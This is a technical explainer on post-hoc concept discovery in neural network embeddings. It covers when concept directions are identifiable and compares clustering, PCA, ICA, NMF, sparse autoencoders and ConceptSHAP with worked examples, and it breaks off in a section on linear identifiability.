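# Post-hoc concept discovery in neural network embeddings: when concept directions can be identified

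## Concept directions and what it means to identify them

Post-hoc concept discovery methods interpret a neural network after it has been trained. The network turns every input into a vector of numbers, and the methods search those vectors for directions that match properties a person would recognise, such as an object's colour or shape. Most of the methods work without labels, so nobody specifies the properties in advance. Researchers use the results to explain single predictions and to find cases where a classifier relies on the wrong cue. In *When are post-hoc conceptual explanations identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) describe such a case, in which ResNet50, a standard image classifier, mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Breaking the prediction down into concepts suggested that darkness had influenced it, and most of the jack-o'-lantern pictures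 did have a dark background.

The network's encoder, f, maps an input x to its embedding, e = f(x). In a classifier, the final layer then computes a score for each class, called a logit, from the embedding. Most methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction, a vector m whose inner product with e rises and falls with the amount of the concept in the input. This direction need not match any single coordinate of e. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022), a review of more than thirty methods, counts any notion as a concept if natural language can describe it and someone could attach it to an image as a label. Examples include rainy weather, a leg, a wooden material and a striped texture.

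Any explanation in terms of concepts depends on which directions represent those concepts, and several sets of directions may fit the same embeddings equally well. Concept directions are identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions leave only one set, up to the order and scale of the concepts.

### Discovery, labelled concepts and bottleneck models

*A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees* (Kůr, Kukučka et al., 2026) classifies concept-based methods by two distinctions. The first is whether the model uses the concepts to make its predictions or an analyst looks for them in a trained model. The second is whether a person specifies the concepts through annotations or an algorithm finds them without annotations. In post-hoc concept discovery, an algorithm looks for concepts in a trained model without annotations.

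*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method that does use annotations. An analyst interested in stripes collects photos of striped objects and a second set of random photos, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart by their activations at one layer of the network. The vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary is the concept activation vector, or CAV. To test whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", the analyst computes the derivative of the zebra logit along the CAV for each zebra image. The concept's score is the share of images for which this derivative is positive. Because even a random set of images yields a vector, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times with new random photos, and discard a concept if its scores do not differ significantly from one half.

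This requires a list of candidate concepts. Leemann and colleagues object that annotation can be prohibitively expensive and that analysts usually don't know beforehand which concepts a model will rely on. An analyst who didn't think to test "darkness" would have missed the problem with the jack-o'-lanterns.

Other researchers build the concepts into the network. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes networks that first predict labelled concepts from the input, such as bone spurs in a medical image, and then predict an outcome, such as the severity of arthritis, from those concepts alone. Training ties each unit of the middle layer to one human label, so the labels determine what each unit represents. Schwalbe calls this a step away from post-hoc explanation. This approach offers little to someone who has a working model and cannot retrain it, an objection that Kim and colleagues raise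 against interpretable-by-design models generally.

Discovery methods do not change the encoder. They find directions without using labels, and a person then names each direction, usually by looking at the images that score highest along it. Without labels, something else has to determine which directions the methods find.

### The formal problem

Leemann and colleagues suppose that K components, with values z = (z₁, …, z_K), generated the data. For pictures of birds, these might include wingspan and beak length. An unknown process g turns the components into an image, x = g(z), and the encoder turns the image into an embedding with K coordinates. They use "component" only for the true factors and "concept" only for the directions an algorithm proposes, because the aim is to show whether the two agree.

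For the directions to exist at all, the embedding must contain the components in linear form:

e = Dz,

where the mixing matrix D has K rows, K columns and full rank. Full rank means that D has an inverse, so different component values always give different embeddings. If a classifier had learned to ignore the floor colour of a scene altogether, the corresponding column of D would be zero and no later analysis of the embeddings could bring floor colour back. Real encoders meet the linear condition only approximately. Leemann and colleagues note that it can be enough for it to hold in one region of the embedding space, if the explanation concerns only inputs from that region.

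The algorithm has the encoder and a collection of inputs. It does not have z, g or D. Its output is a matrix M whose K rows are the proposed concept directions, so that Me lists the concept scores of an input. It succeeds if

Me = PSz for every z,

where P is a permutation matrix, which only reorders the entries, and S is an invertible diagonal matrix, which only rescales them. Take a scene whose components are floor colour, object size and orientation, in that order. An algorithm that returned −2 times the size, then the floor colour, then half the orientation would have succeeded completely. One that returned floor colour plus a tenth of the object size as its first score would have failed, though perhaps not by much. Substituting e = Dz gives MD = PS, or M = PSD⁻¹: the correct answers are exactly the rows of the inverse mixing matrix, in any order and at any non-zero scale.

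Recovery in this sense is a minimum requirement. Leemann and colleagues argue that if a method cannot find the components that generated the data, even when their number is known, there is no reason to think it reliable elsewhere. The criterion does not require that a person recognise what the method finds. A true component may have no everyday name, or it may be one of several that make up a named property. Schwalbe similarly notes that networks trained to separate independent factors of variation often learn features that do not match human categories. Ordinary photographs also have no agreed list of components, so Leemann and colleagues could not compute recovery scores for their own test on bird photographs.

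### Why the embeddings alone do not fix the directions

Collect N embeddings as the rows of a matrix E, and the component values of the same inputs as the rows of Z. The model e = Dz then reads E = ZV, with V the transpose of D. Now pick any invertible K × K matrix R. Since R⁻¹R is the identity,

E = ZV = (ZR⁻¹)(RV).

The right-hand side factorises the same embeddings with different scores and directions. It reproduces every entry of E exactly, and the same R works for any number of embeddings, so collecting more data does not help distinguish the two factorisations.

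R has K² entries, but under the success criterion only K scale factors and the order of the components can remain undetermined. With six components, assumptions have to determine the other 30 numbers. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) met the same problem in recordings of brain activity. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, they write that the factorisation is not unique and that different assumptions generally lead to different factorisations.

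A small calculation shows what is at stake for an explanation. Let an input have the embedding (2, 1) and let the class weights be (1, 1), so that the logit is 2 + 1 = 3. The contribution of a concept to the logit is its score times the weight the class gives to its direction. Kůr and colleagues show that ICE, an established discovery method, computes its explanations this way. In the original axes the two concepts contribute 2 and 1. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees and the first concept contributes 3 and the second nothing. If the axes need not be perpendicular, almost anything is possible:

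| Concept axes | Scores | Class weight per axis | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 2 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 2 and 1 | 3 |
| (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | 2.12 and −0.71 | 1.41 and 0 | 3 and 0 | 3 |
| (1, 0) and (5, 1) | −3 and 1 | 1 and 6 | −3 and 6 | 3 |

Suppose the first of the original axes is darkness and the second is an orange glow. For the same network and image, darkness accounts for two thirds of the score in the first row, a blend of darkness and glow accounts for all of it in the second, and darkness lowers the score in the third.

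Checking how faithfully the concepts reproduce the network does not distinguish the rows of the table. Kůr and colleagues prove that if concept scores rebuild the embedding with a small error, the rebuilt embedding gives nearly the original prediction, provided the last part of the network does not magnify small changes too much. If the reconstruction and the final layer are both linear, the contributions also add up exactly to the rebuilt logit, apart from the constant bias term. Every row rebuilds (2, 1) with no error, and its contributions add up to 3. A low reconstruction error is therefore no evidence that a method has found the right axes.

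The calculation also explains why the criterion allows the recovered directions to differ from the true ones in order and scale, but in no other way. Doubling a concept's score halves the class weight per unit of that concept, so their product, the concept's contribution, stays the same. Flipping the sign of a direction turns "dark" into "light" and changes the sign of both factors, which also leaves the contribution unchanged. Mixing two concepts does change the contributions, and therefore the explanation.

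Concept directions can also be partly identified. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) studies a set of prediction tasks that all depend on the same few hidden dimensions of the input. Under suitable conditions, the tasks determine the subspace those dimensions span, but any rotation of the axes within it predicts equally well. We would then know which subspace contains the concepts, but not which direction corresponds to each concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) describes identifiability in general as the set of transformations that leave the model's probability distribution unchanged, and adds that a smaller set usually requires stronger assumptions. A method that narrows the set from all invertible matrices to permutations and scalings will therefore usually need stronger assumptions.

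Assumptions can concern the data or the encoder. One common choice is a rule about how concept scores vary across inputs, but such a rule can make the answer unique and still select the wrong directions. For example, singular value decomposition picks out perpendicular directions by how much the embeddings vary along them. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025), a study of a widely used model for images and text, points out that these directions have no inherent tie to human concepts.

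### Encoding directions and reading directions

"The direction of a concept" is ambiguous because each component has two directions. Its encoding direction is a column of D, the direction in which the embedding moves when that component changes and the others stay fixed. Its reading direction is a row of D⁻¹, the vector whose inner product with the embedding gives the component's value. The two generally point in different directions unless the columns of D are perpendicular.

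Take two components and the mixing matrix

D = [[1, 0.6], [0, 0.8]], with inverse D⁻¹ = [[1, −0.75], [0, 1.25]].

Raising component 1 by one unit moves the embedding by (1, 0), and raising component 2 by one unit moves it by (0.6, 0.8). To read component 2 from the embedding, we take the dot product with (0, 1.25), which points about 37 degrees away from (0.6, 0.8). The reading vector has to be perpendicular to (1, 0), since otherwise a change in component 1 would change the reading.

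Confusing the reading direction with the encoding direction gives wrong numbers both when measuring a component and when changing it. With z = (2, 1), the embedding is (2.6, 0.8). The inner product with the reading direction is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the true value of component 2. The inner product with the encoding direction is 0.6 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 2.2, because it also includes 0.6 times component 1. Moving the embedding along the reading direction to increase component 2 also changes component 1. A step of (0, 1.25) raises component 2 by 1.56 but lowers component 1 by 0.94.

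Haufe and colleagues worked this out for neuroscience, where they call encoding directions activation patterns and reading directions extraction filters. In their simplest example, one measurement channel records a signal plus a strong disturbance such as the heartbeat, and a second records only the disturbance. The best way to extract the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so the filter is (1, −1). Someone who took large weights as a sign of where the signal sits would wrongly conclude that it is in both channels. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon deciding where to cut on this basis. When there are as many factors as channels, the patterns can be recovered by inverting and transposing the matrix of filters. As they point out, this does not make the factorisation unique, so the patterns are only as correct as the decomposition that produced the filters.

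The same confusion affects concept vectors in image networks. A CAV is the weight vector of a classifier trained to separate two sets of images, so it behaves like a reading direction. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) compared it with an estimate of the encoding direction. For a yes-or-no concept, this estimate is the mean activation with the concept minus the mean without it. They added artificial concepts to images, such as a timestamp on skin-lesion photographs or extra brightness in hand X-rays, so they could produce each image with and without the concept and knew the true encoding direction. Across all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network and on three datasets, the difference of means was closer to the true direction, while the classifier weights separated the two sets of images better.

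The difference of means equals the encoding direction only if the concept is uncorrelated with other components. In a collection where jack-o'-lanterns mostly appear at night, subtracting the two means gives a direction that mixes jack-o'-lantern with darkness.

In the formal problem above, the rows of M are reading directions, since Me has to return component values. Many discovery methods instead describe their output as vectors that add up to the embedding, which are encoding directions. With K independent directions in K dimensions, inverting the matrix converts either kind into the other, but we have to know which kind a method returns before comparing its output with anything else. Explaining a single prediction requires both kinds. In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) compute a concept's contribution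 in one image patch by multiplying the amount of the concept in the patch by the effect of each unit on the logit. The reading direction gives the amount, and the encoding direction together with the class weights gives the effect.

### Recovery, consistency and use

A claim that a method "found a concept" can mean that the direction it returned matches a component that generated the data, that the method returns the same direction on every run, or that the network's output depends on that direction. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true of a direction when another is false.

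Recovery means that Me = PSz, and in practice researchers measure how nearly this holds. Testing it directly requires the true components, which researchers have for synthetic scenes but almost never for natural data. Testing consistency requires only a second run of the method. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) defines consistency for sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each embedding from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. Two sparse autoencoders trained independently on unlimited data from the same source are nearly identifiable if their dictionaries and coefficients agree within a small tolerance after reordering the entries of one dictionary and flipping some signs. Nelson and colleagues call this statistical identifiability and distinguish it from structural identifiability, the recovery of the true concepts.

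If every run recovered the components, any two runs would agree up to order and scale, so persistent disagreement rules out reliable recovery. Agreement, however, does not show that the runs recovered the components. An algorithm that ignored the data and always returned the coordinate axes would be perfectly consistent, but it would recover the components only if the encoder happened to store one per coordinate. Agreement between different networks is also insufficient. *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) notes that earlier theoretical results showed that the representations of separately obtained models are aligned with each other, but not with the true variables behind the data.

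Whether the network uses a direction is again a separate question. Doumanoglou and colleagues stress that a reading direction can locate a concept in an image without showing whether later layers respond to it. With the mixing matrix from the previous example, suppose the class weights are (0.8, −0.6). These weights are perpendicular to (0.6, 0.8), the encoding direction of component 2, so the logit is 0.8 × z₁. The reading direction for component 2 still recovers its value exactly, but the class score does not depend on that value.

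A sensitivity test along component 2's encoding direction correctly gives a logit derivative of zero. Along the reading direction (0, 1.25), the derivative is −0.75, which wrongly suggests that component 2 counts against the class. The negative value comes entirely from component 1, which falls when the embedding moves that way.

A network can also depend on a direction that matches no component. In the table above, the rotated axis (0.71, 0.71) accounts for the whole logit of 3 because it is the direction of the class weights. Every linear classifier has such an axis, and it would score highly on a test of influence whether or not anything in the world varies along it.

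## How the discovery methods work

Most concept discovery methods reconstruct a network's embeddings from a limited set of directions. They differ in what they require of the directions and their scores. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) expresses clustering, principal component analysis (PCA), non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) and sparse autoencoders as one optimisation problem under different constraints. Independent component analysis (ICA) also fits this form. ConceptSHAP fits it only loosely because it trains its directions on a classifier's predictions.

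### One factorisation, several constraints

Let the rows of E be N embeddings with d coordinates each. A method looks for a matrix of codes Z, with N rows and m columns, and a dictionary V, with m rows and d columns, such that

E ≈ ZV.

It usually minimises ‖E − ZV‖², the sum of squared errors over all entries. This approximates each embedding as a weighted sum of the m atoms in V, where the weights are the embedding's concept scores. The atoms are encoding directions because their weighted sum reconstructs the embedding. In the previous section's exact factorisation E = ZV, Z held the true component values. Here both Z and V are estimates, and m can be smaller or larger than d.

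Different sets of atoms can give a low squared error, so the choice among them depends on each method's constraint. Clustering allows one active atom per embedding. PCA requires perpendicular atoms, ICA independent scores, and NMF non-negative scores and atoms, while a sparse autoencoder allows only a few active scores per embedding. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (Rocchi, Fel and Franchi, 2025) adds archetypal analysis to this list, which requires every atom to be a weighted average of real embeddings.

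A row of E can be the embedding of a whole image, an image segment, a crop, a word in a text, or one position in a feature map (the grid of activations that a convolutional network computes). This choice matters because a wheel and a car window that always occur together in whole photographs may occur separately in crops.

After finding the atoms, most methods rank them by their influence on a class score. Fel, Boutin and colleagues treat this ranking as a separate step. The ranking affects which concepts an analyst looks at, but not the directions themselves.

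Four embeddings with two coordinates each are enough to show how much the constraint matters:

(2, 2), (7, 0), (0, 4) and (5, 2).

### Clustering image segments: ACE

*Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) introduced Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), which explains one class of a trained classifier at a time. The paper applied ACE to Inception-V3, an image classifier, using 50 training images from each of 100 classes.

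ACE first divides each image three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, using a fast segmentation algorithm called SLIC, so that textures, object parts and whole objects can each appear as a segment. It then enlarges every segment to the network's input size, fills the empty area with grey, and records the activations at a late layer.

K-means clustering then sorts these embeddings into 25 clusters. It alternates between assigning each embedding to the nearest cluster centre and moving each centre to the mean of its embeddings. ACE keeps the 40 segments closest to each centre. It drops clusters that have very few members or whose segments come from only one or a few images, such as a cluster of grass segments from a single photograph of a police van. Finally, it ranks the remaining clusters with the sensitivity score that Kim and colleagues devised for labelled concepts.

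An analyst receives a ranked list of segment collections. For the class "basketball", the top collection showed the players' jerseys and not the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. The list can also contain near-duplicates. For example, ACE returned wavy, calm and shiny sea as three concepts with similarly high scores.

In the factorisation, each row of Z contains a single 1 and the rows of V are the cluster centres. With two clusters, the four example embeddings have the centres (1, 3) and (6, 1), and the embedding (7, 0) is rebuilt as (6, 1). A segment that shows two concepts can belong to only one of them, which Fel, Boutin and colleagues regard as the main limitation of the method. However, every rebuilt embedding is a cluster centre, so it stays close to activations that the network produces.

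Accounts of ACE disagree about what its concept vector is. Schwalbe takes it to be the cluster centre, as do Fel, Boutin and colleagues. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) describes it as the weight vector of a linear classifier trained on the cluster's segments. The weight vector is a CAV, and so a reading direction, whereas the cluster centre is an average of embeddings and also contains whatever else those segments have in common.

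ACE needs input that can be cut into parts, a chosen number of clusters, and gradients for the final ranking, though not for the clustering. *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024) uses ACE to find which parts of leaf images matter to networks that diagnose plant diseases.

### Perpendicular directions and independent scores: PCA and ICA

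PCA subtracts the mean embedding, computes the covariance matrix of the centred embeddings, and returns the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These directions are perpendicular, and the scores along them are uncorrelated. The embeddings vary most along the first direction. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, no other m directions reconstruct the centred embeddings with a smaller squared error.

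The example embeddings have mean (3.5, 2). Their first principal direction is (0.89, −0.45), which accounts for 97% of the variance, and the second is (0.45, 0.89). Because the directions are perpendicular unit vectors, each is both the encoding and the reading direction of its concept.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues applied three methods to the penultimate layer of ResNet50, using 16,000 images for each of ten ImageNet classes. The relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, and the order was the same in two other networks.

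They also describe two weaknesses of PCA. It finds directions of high variation, so it can miss a concept that is present in every example. For example, if every photograph of a dog shows its head, the head adds nothing to the variance. PCA also does not restrict signs, so its reconstruction of an embedding can contain negative values. Many networks would never produce these values because they set negative activations to zero with a function called ReLU. Researchers often use PCA as the baseline for a new discovery method, as in the experiments on ICE and ConceptSHAP described below.

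Uncorrelated scores can still depend on each other. In the example, a first PCA score of 4.02 always comes with a second score of −0.22, and a first score of 1.34 with a second score of 0.67. ICA searches for directions whose scores are independent, so that knowing one score gives no information about the others. Leemann and colleagues connected this older technique from signal processing to concept discovery.

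The usual procedure first rescales the PCA scores to have equal variance. Any rotation of the rescaled scores leaves them uncorrelated, so correlation can't distinguish one rotation from another. An algorithm such as fastICA therefore looks for the rotation that makes the distribution of each score as unlike a bell curve as possible. A sum of independent quantities usually has a distribution closer to a bell curve than the quantities themselves do, so scores with distributions far from a bell curve are probably not mixtures.

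For the four embeddings the answer is exact. Each of them equals

(3.5, 2) ± ½ (5, −2) ± ½ (−2, 2),

and each combination of signs occurs once. The scores ½ and −½ along one direction therefore tell us nothing about the score along the other, and ICA returns the encoding directions (5, −2) and (−2, 2). They are not perpendicular, so the reading directions differ from them. To read the first score, we subtract the mean and take the inner product with (⅓, ⅓). For (7, 0) this gives (3.5 − 2)/3 = ½.

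ICA needs only the embeddings. It returns at most as many concepts as the embedding has coordinates, and an analyst who wants fewer usually reduces the dimension with PCA first. The order of the directions is meaningless because the rescaling removes the differences in variance. Leemann and colleagues also propose two methods, disjoint mechanism analysis and independent mechanism analysis, which replace ICA's independence assumption with conditions on how each component changes the image.

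### Concepts that can only add: NMF

NMF requires every entry of Z and V to be zero or positive. A concept can then add to an embedding but never cancel part of another concept, so the atoms tend to correspond to parts of objects. The embeddings must also be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU.

This requirement determines the atoms in the example, though it rarely does so as neatly for real embeddings. Non-negative vectors can add up to (7, 0) only if every vector in the sum has a second coordinate of zero, so one atom must lie along the horizontal axis. By the same argument, (0, 4) requires an atom along the vertical axis. NMF therefore returns (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the scores are the coordinates.

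No known algorithm solves the general problem efficiently. If one factor is fixed, however, finding the other is a least-squares problem with non-negative unknowns. Solvers therefore alternate between updating Z and V until the error stops falling. This leads to a local minimum, which can depend on the starting values. Adding a concept also changes all the atoms, whereas PCA keeps the existing directions and adds another.

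*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) uses NMF in a method called ICE. Each position in the last feature map is a separate row of E, so n images with h × w positions and c channels give E n × h × w rows and c columns. For each image, a concept's scores form a small map of where the concept occurs. In a network that averages the feature map and applies one linear layer, the weight of a concept for a class is exactly the inner product of the concept's atom with the class weights.

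Zhang and colleagues also put k-means and PCA through the same procedure, for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and between 5 and 50 concepts per class. They replaced the feature maps with their reconstructions and checked whether the network's predictions changed. PCA preserved the predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means did worst. They nevertheless preferred NMF because people understood its concepts better. (Rocchi and colleagues list ICE under the perpendicularity constraint, which describes the PCA variant and not the one its developers recommend.)

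A later method, *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022), applies NMF to embeddings of image crops. It starts from all the images that the network assigns to a class, including those it misclassifies, because the goal is to explain the network, not the labels. It takes random crops, resizes them, and averages each feature map over its positions to get one embedding per crop. For a new image, it keeps the atoms from NMF fixed and finds the non-negative scores that best reconstruct the embedding.

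Using crops avoids the grey filling that ACE puts around its segments, which can itself affect the activations. Fel, Picard and colleagues also criticize ICE, which they say treats grass at the bottom of an image and grass at the top as different concepts. This is hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' description of ICE, in which all positions share one set of atoms, although the activations for grass may differ somewhat between positions.

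CRAFT can also split a concept that makes no sense to the analyst. It selects the 10% of crops with the highest scores for that concept and factorises their activations at an earlier layer, where the network may not yet have merged the concept's parts. To rank the concepts, it multiplies their scores by random numbers between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the resulting variation in the class score each concept accounts for, alone or in combination with others. When ResNet50 classified an astronaut on the moon as a shovel, CRAFT attributed the error mainly to two concepts, which its developers named "dirt" and "ski pants". Training photographs of shovels often showed people in ski clothing clearing snow.

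Finding the atoms and scores requires no gradients. CRAFT needs gradients if the analyst uses a gradient-based technique to compute the heatmaps that locate a concept in the image. Both ICE and CRAFT require the analyst to choose the number of concepts. *Evaluating the Stability of Semantic Concept Representations in CNNs for Robust Explainability* (2023) uses ICE instead of clustering to find candidate concepts, partly because ICE has fewer settings to tune.

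### Few active scores: sparse autoencoders

Let e be an embedding with d coordinates, and let the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder have m atoms. The autoencoder computes

- encoder: a = W(e − b)
- sparsifier: z = σ(a)
- decoder: ê = Vᵀz + b′

W has m rows and d columns, and b and b′ are offsets that many versions set equal. Each row of W is a reading vector, and its inner product with the centred embedding gives a provisional score. The function σ sets most of the scores to zero, and the decoder adds up the atoms whose scores are nonzero. Gradient descent adjusts W, V and the offsets together.

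The two standard designs obtain their zeros in different ways. In the older one, σ is a ReLU, which removes negative scores, and the loss contains a penalty on the sum of the absolute scores, the L1 norm:

loss = ‖e − ê‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

A larger λ produces more zeros but also shrinks the nonzero scores. Suppose an embedding lies 3 units along a single atom of length one. Minimising (3 − z)² + λz gives z = 3 − λ/2, so with λ = 1 the score is 2.5 instead of 3. The atoms also need a fixed or limited length. Otherwise training could reduce the penalty by doubling the atoms' lengths and halving the scores, without changing the reconstruction.

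A TopK autoencoder drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest provisional scores of each embedding, setting the others to zero. This fixes the number of active atoms, and without the penalty, training no longer favors smaller scores. Nelson and colleagues describe TopK as the most popular choice in 2026. Rocchi and colleagues also list BatchTopK and JumpReLU, which use other rules to decide which scores stay active.

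PCA, ICA and most uses of NMF return no more atoms than the embedding has coordinates. Sparse autoencoders normally have many more because, as Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position*, a large collection of texts or images involves many concepts, but a single sentence or picture contains only a few. An embedding space with 2,000 coordinates has at most 2,000 linearly independent directions, but more than 2,000 concept directions can share the space if only a few concepts are active at once.

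When there are more atoms than coordinates, an embedding has more than one code, even if the dictionary is fixed. Take four atoms of length one in the plane, each pointing towards one of the example embeddings: (1, 0), (0.93, 0.37), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1). The embedding (5, 2) equals 5 times the first atom plus 2 times the last, but it also equals 5.39 times the second. A TopK rule with k = 1 permits only the second solution. If the encoder uses the atoms themselves as reading vectors and has no offset, the provisional scores are 5, 5.39, 4.95 and 2. The sparsifier keeps 5.39, and the decoder returns (5, 2) exactly. The same autoencoder also rebuilds the other three embeddings exactly.

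Classical sparse coding searches for the best combination of k atoms for each embedding separately, which quickly becomes intractable. An autoencoder replaces this search with one matrix multiplication and the sparsifier, which makes it fast enough to train on billions of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. Nelson and colleagues point out that such a simple encoder may fail to find the best sparse code even for its own dictionary. They also note that ReLU and TopK allow only positive scores, so dictionaries often contain pairs of opposite atoms. Their modified autoencoder, iSAE, allows negative scores.

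Training requires only a large supply of embeddings, without class labels or gradients from the original network. The analyst chooses the number of atoms and either λ or k. Naming the atoms takes more work than with the other methods because there may be thousands of them. Peng and colleagues describe a common solution, in which a language model compares texts that activate an atom strongly with texts that do not and suggests a description.

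Sparse autoencoders are used mainly in language model research. Researchers at Anthropic, for example, found an atom for the Golden Gate Bridge and used it to make a chatbot bring up the bridge in its replies. Other researchers train sparse autoencoders on embeddings from vision and biological models, or on news headlines and speeches in Congress to find topics that predict readers' clicks or a speaker's party. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave the method lower priority after simple baselines did better at detecting concepts named in advance and at steering models towards them. Peng and colleagues reply that these tests used known concepts, and that the strength of sparse autoencoders is finding unknown ones.

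### The same embeddings under different constraints

The table collects the results for the four example embeddings. The scores for PCA and ICA are relative to the mean, (3.5, 2).

| Method | Directions | Scores of (7, 0) | Rebuilt as |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-means, two clusters | (1, 3) and (6, 1) | 0 and 1 | (6, 1) |
| PCA | (0.89, −0.45) and (0.45, 0.89) | 4.02 and −0.22 | (7, 0) |
| ICA | (5, −2) and (−2, 2) | 0.5 and −0.5 | (7, 0) |
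| NMF | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 7 and 0 | (7, 0) |
| TopK autoencoder, four atoms, k = 1 | (1, 0), (0.93, 0.37), (0.71, 0.71) and (0, 1) | 7, 0, 0 and 0 | (7, 0) |

Every method except k-means rebuilds all four embeddings perfectly. Which directions are correct depends on how the embeddings were produced. ICA's directions are correct if the embeddings came from two independent components, each with two possible values. NMF's are correct if the components are non-negative amounts and (7, 0) comes from an input that contains only one of them.

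### Concept vectors trained on predictions: ConceptSHAP

Yeh and colleagues instead require a set of concepts whose scores contain enough information to reproduce the classifier's decisions, and they call such a set complete. ConceptSHAP is the name of their importance score, but people often use it for the whole method.

The method divides an input into parts. In VGG16, for example, the last convolutional layer has a 7 × 7 grid, so an image has 49 parts with 512 activations each. For every part, the method computes the inner product between the activations and each of m unit-length concept vectors, which are reading directions. It then sets values below a threshold to zero and rescales the resulting list of scores. A small network g, with one hidden layer of 500 units, maps the scores back to activations, which the remaining layers of the classifier use to make a prediction.

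The completeness of a set of concepts is

η = (accuracy from the scores − chance) / (original accuracy − chance),

with the best g that training can find. Suppose a classifier for 50 animal species is right 90% of the time, and 80% of the time when it receives only what g rebuilds from the concept scores. Chance is 2%, so η = 78/88, or about 0.89.

Gradient descent adjusts the concept vectors and g together while the classifier stays fixed. It maximises the probability of the correct class plus two further terms. The first rewards each concept vector for lying close to its nearest image parts in the training data, so that those parts look alike to a person. The second penalises similarity between concept vectors. On a set of animal photographs, Yeh and colleagues began with 70 vectors and had 53 left after removing near-duplicates. Because the method works on all classes at once, several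 classes can share a concept. For example, one vector responded to grass and mattered for classifying squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

The method replaces the linear decoder V in the factorisation E ≈ ZV with g and measures the error at the classifier's output instead of at the embedding. Yeh and colleagues show that PCA would maximise a version of the same objective under very strict conditions. They do not expect those conditions to hold in practice, because later layers can turn a small change in the activations into a large change in the output.

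The flexibility of g makes the concept vectors harder to identify. If we ignore the threshold and the rescaling, replacing the vectors with any other set that spans the same subspace gives scores that are an invertible mixture of the old ones. A sufficiently flexible g can undo this mixture and reach the same completeness. The choice of vectors within the subspace then depends on the two added terms, which concern the similarity of image parts and of vectors.

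The method ranks concepts by their Shapley values, which come from game theory. A concept's importance is the average amount by which it raises η when it joins a subset of the other concepts. For example, if a class depends on whether exactly one of two properties is present, either property alone leaves the classifier at chance, so η is 0, while both together give η = 1. Each concept then receives an importance of 0.5. A score based on first derivatives, like the one in ACE, could overlook both.

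ConceptSHAP requires more access than the other methods. It needs class labels and gradients through the later layers of the classifier, so it cannot explain an encoder without a classifier. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) compares its own measure with completeness and objects that learning g can take a long time.

### Constraints, outputs and required access

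All of the methods leave the choice of layer to the analyst, although CRAFT can move to earlier layers to split a concept.

| Method | Constraint | Output | Analyst chooses | Required access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | One active cluster per segment | Groups of image segments and their centres, for one class | Segment sizes, number of clusters | Images of the class, activations; gradients for the ranking |
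| PCA | Perpendicular atoms, uncorrelated scores | Directions in order of variance | Number of directions | Embeddings |
| ICA | Independent scores | Reading directions; their inverse gives the encoding directions | Number of directions, at most d | Embeddings |
| NMF (ICE, CRAFT) | Non-negative atoms and scores | Encoding directions and scores | Number of concepts | Non-negative activations: feature maps for ICE, embeddings of crops for CRAFT; gradients for some heatmaps |
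| Sparse autoencoder | Few active scores | Reading vectors in the encoder, encoding directions in the decoder | Number of atoms, λ or k | A large number of embeddings |
| ConceptSHAP | Scores suffice for the classifier's prediction | Reading directions, the network g, importance scores | Number of concepts, threshold, weights of the added terms | Activations of input parts, class labels, gradients through the later layers |

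## Whether training leaves concepts as directions

The guarantees for concept discovery all assume that e = Dz. Under this assumption, raising the object size in a scene from 0.2 to 0.3 moves the embedding by the same vector as raising it from 0.7 to 0.8, whether the object is a red cube or a blue sphere. But an encoder is a non-linear function of the pixels, so it could instead store size along a curve, or along different directions for different shapes.

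The linear representation hypothesis is that trained networks store concepts as directions. Early support came from Mikolov and colleagues, who observed in 2013 that adding the difference between the word vectors for "woman" and "man" to the vector for "king" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume a version of the hypothesis with sparse concept scores, and note that their uniqueness theorem does not prove that such features exist. Other researchers have tried to derive linearity from how networks are trained.

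### Networks with the same predictions

Most classifiers and language models turn an embedding e into probabilities with the softmax function:

p(y | x) = exp(w_y · e) / Σ exp(w_y′ · e),

where the sum runs over all possible outputs y′. The output y is a class or the next token of a text, and w_y is its weight vector in the final layer. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that if two such networks have d-dimensional embeddings and make identical predictions, their embeddings differ only by an invertible linear map. The theorem requires a diversity condition: there must be d pairs of outputs (a, b) for which the differences w_a − w_b are linearly independent in both networks.

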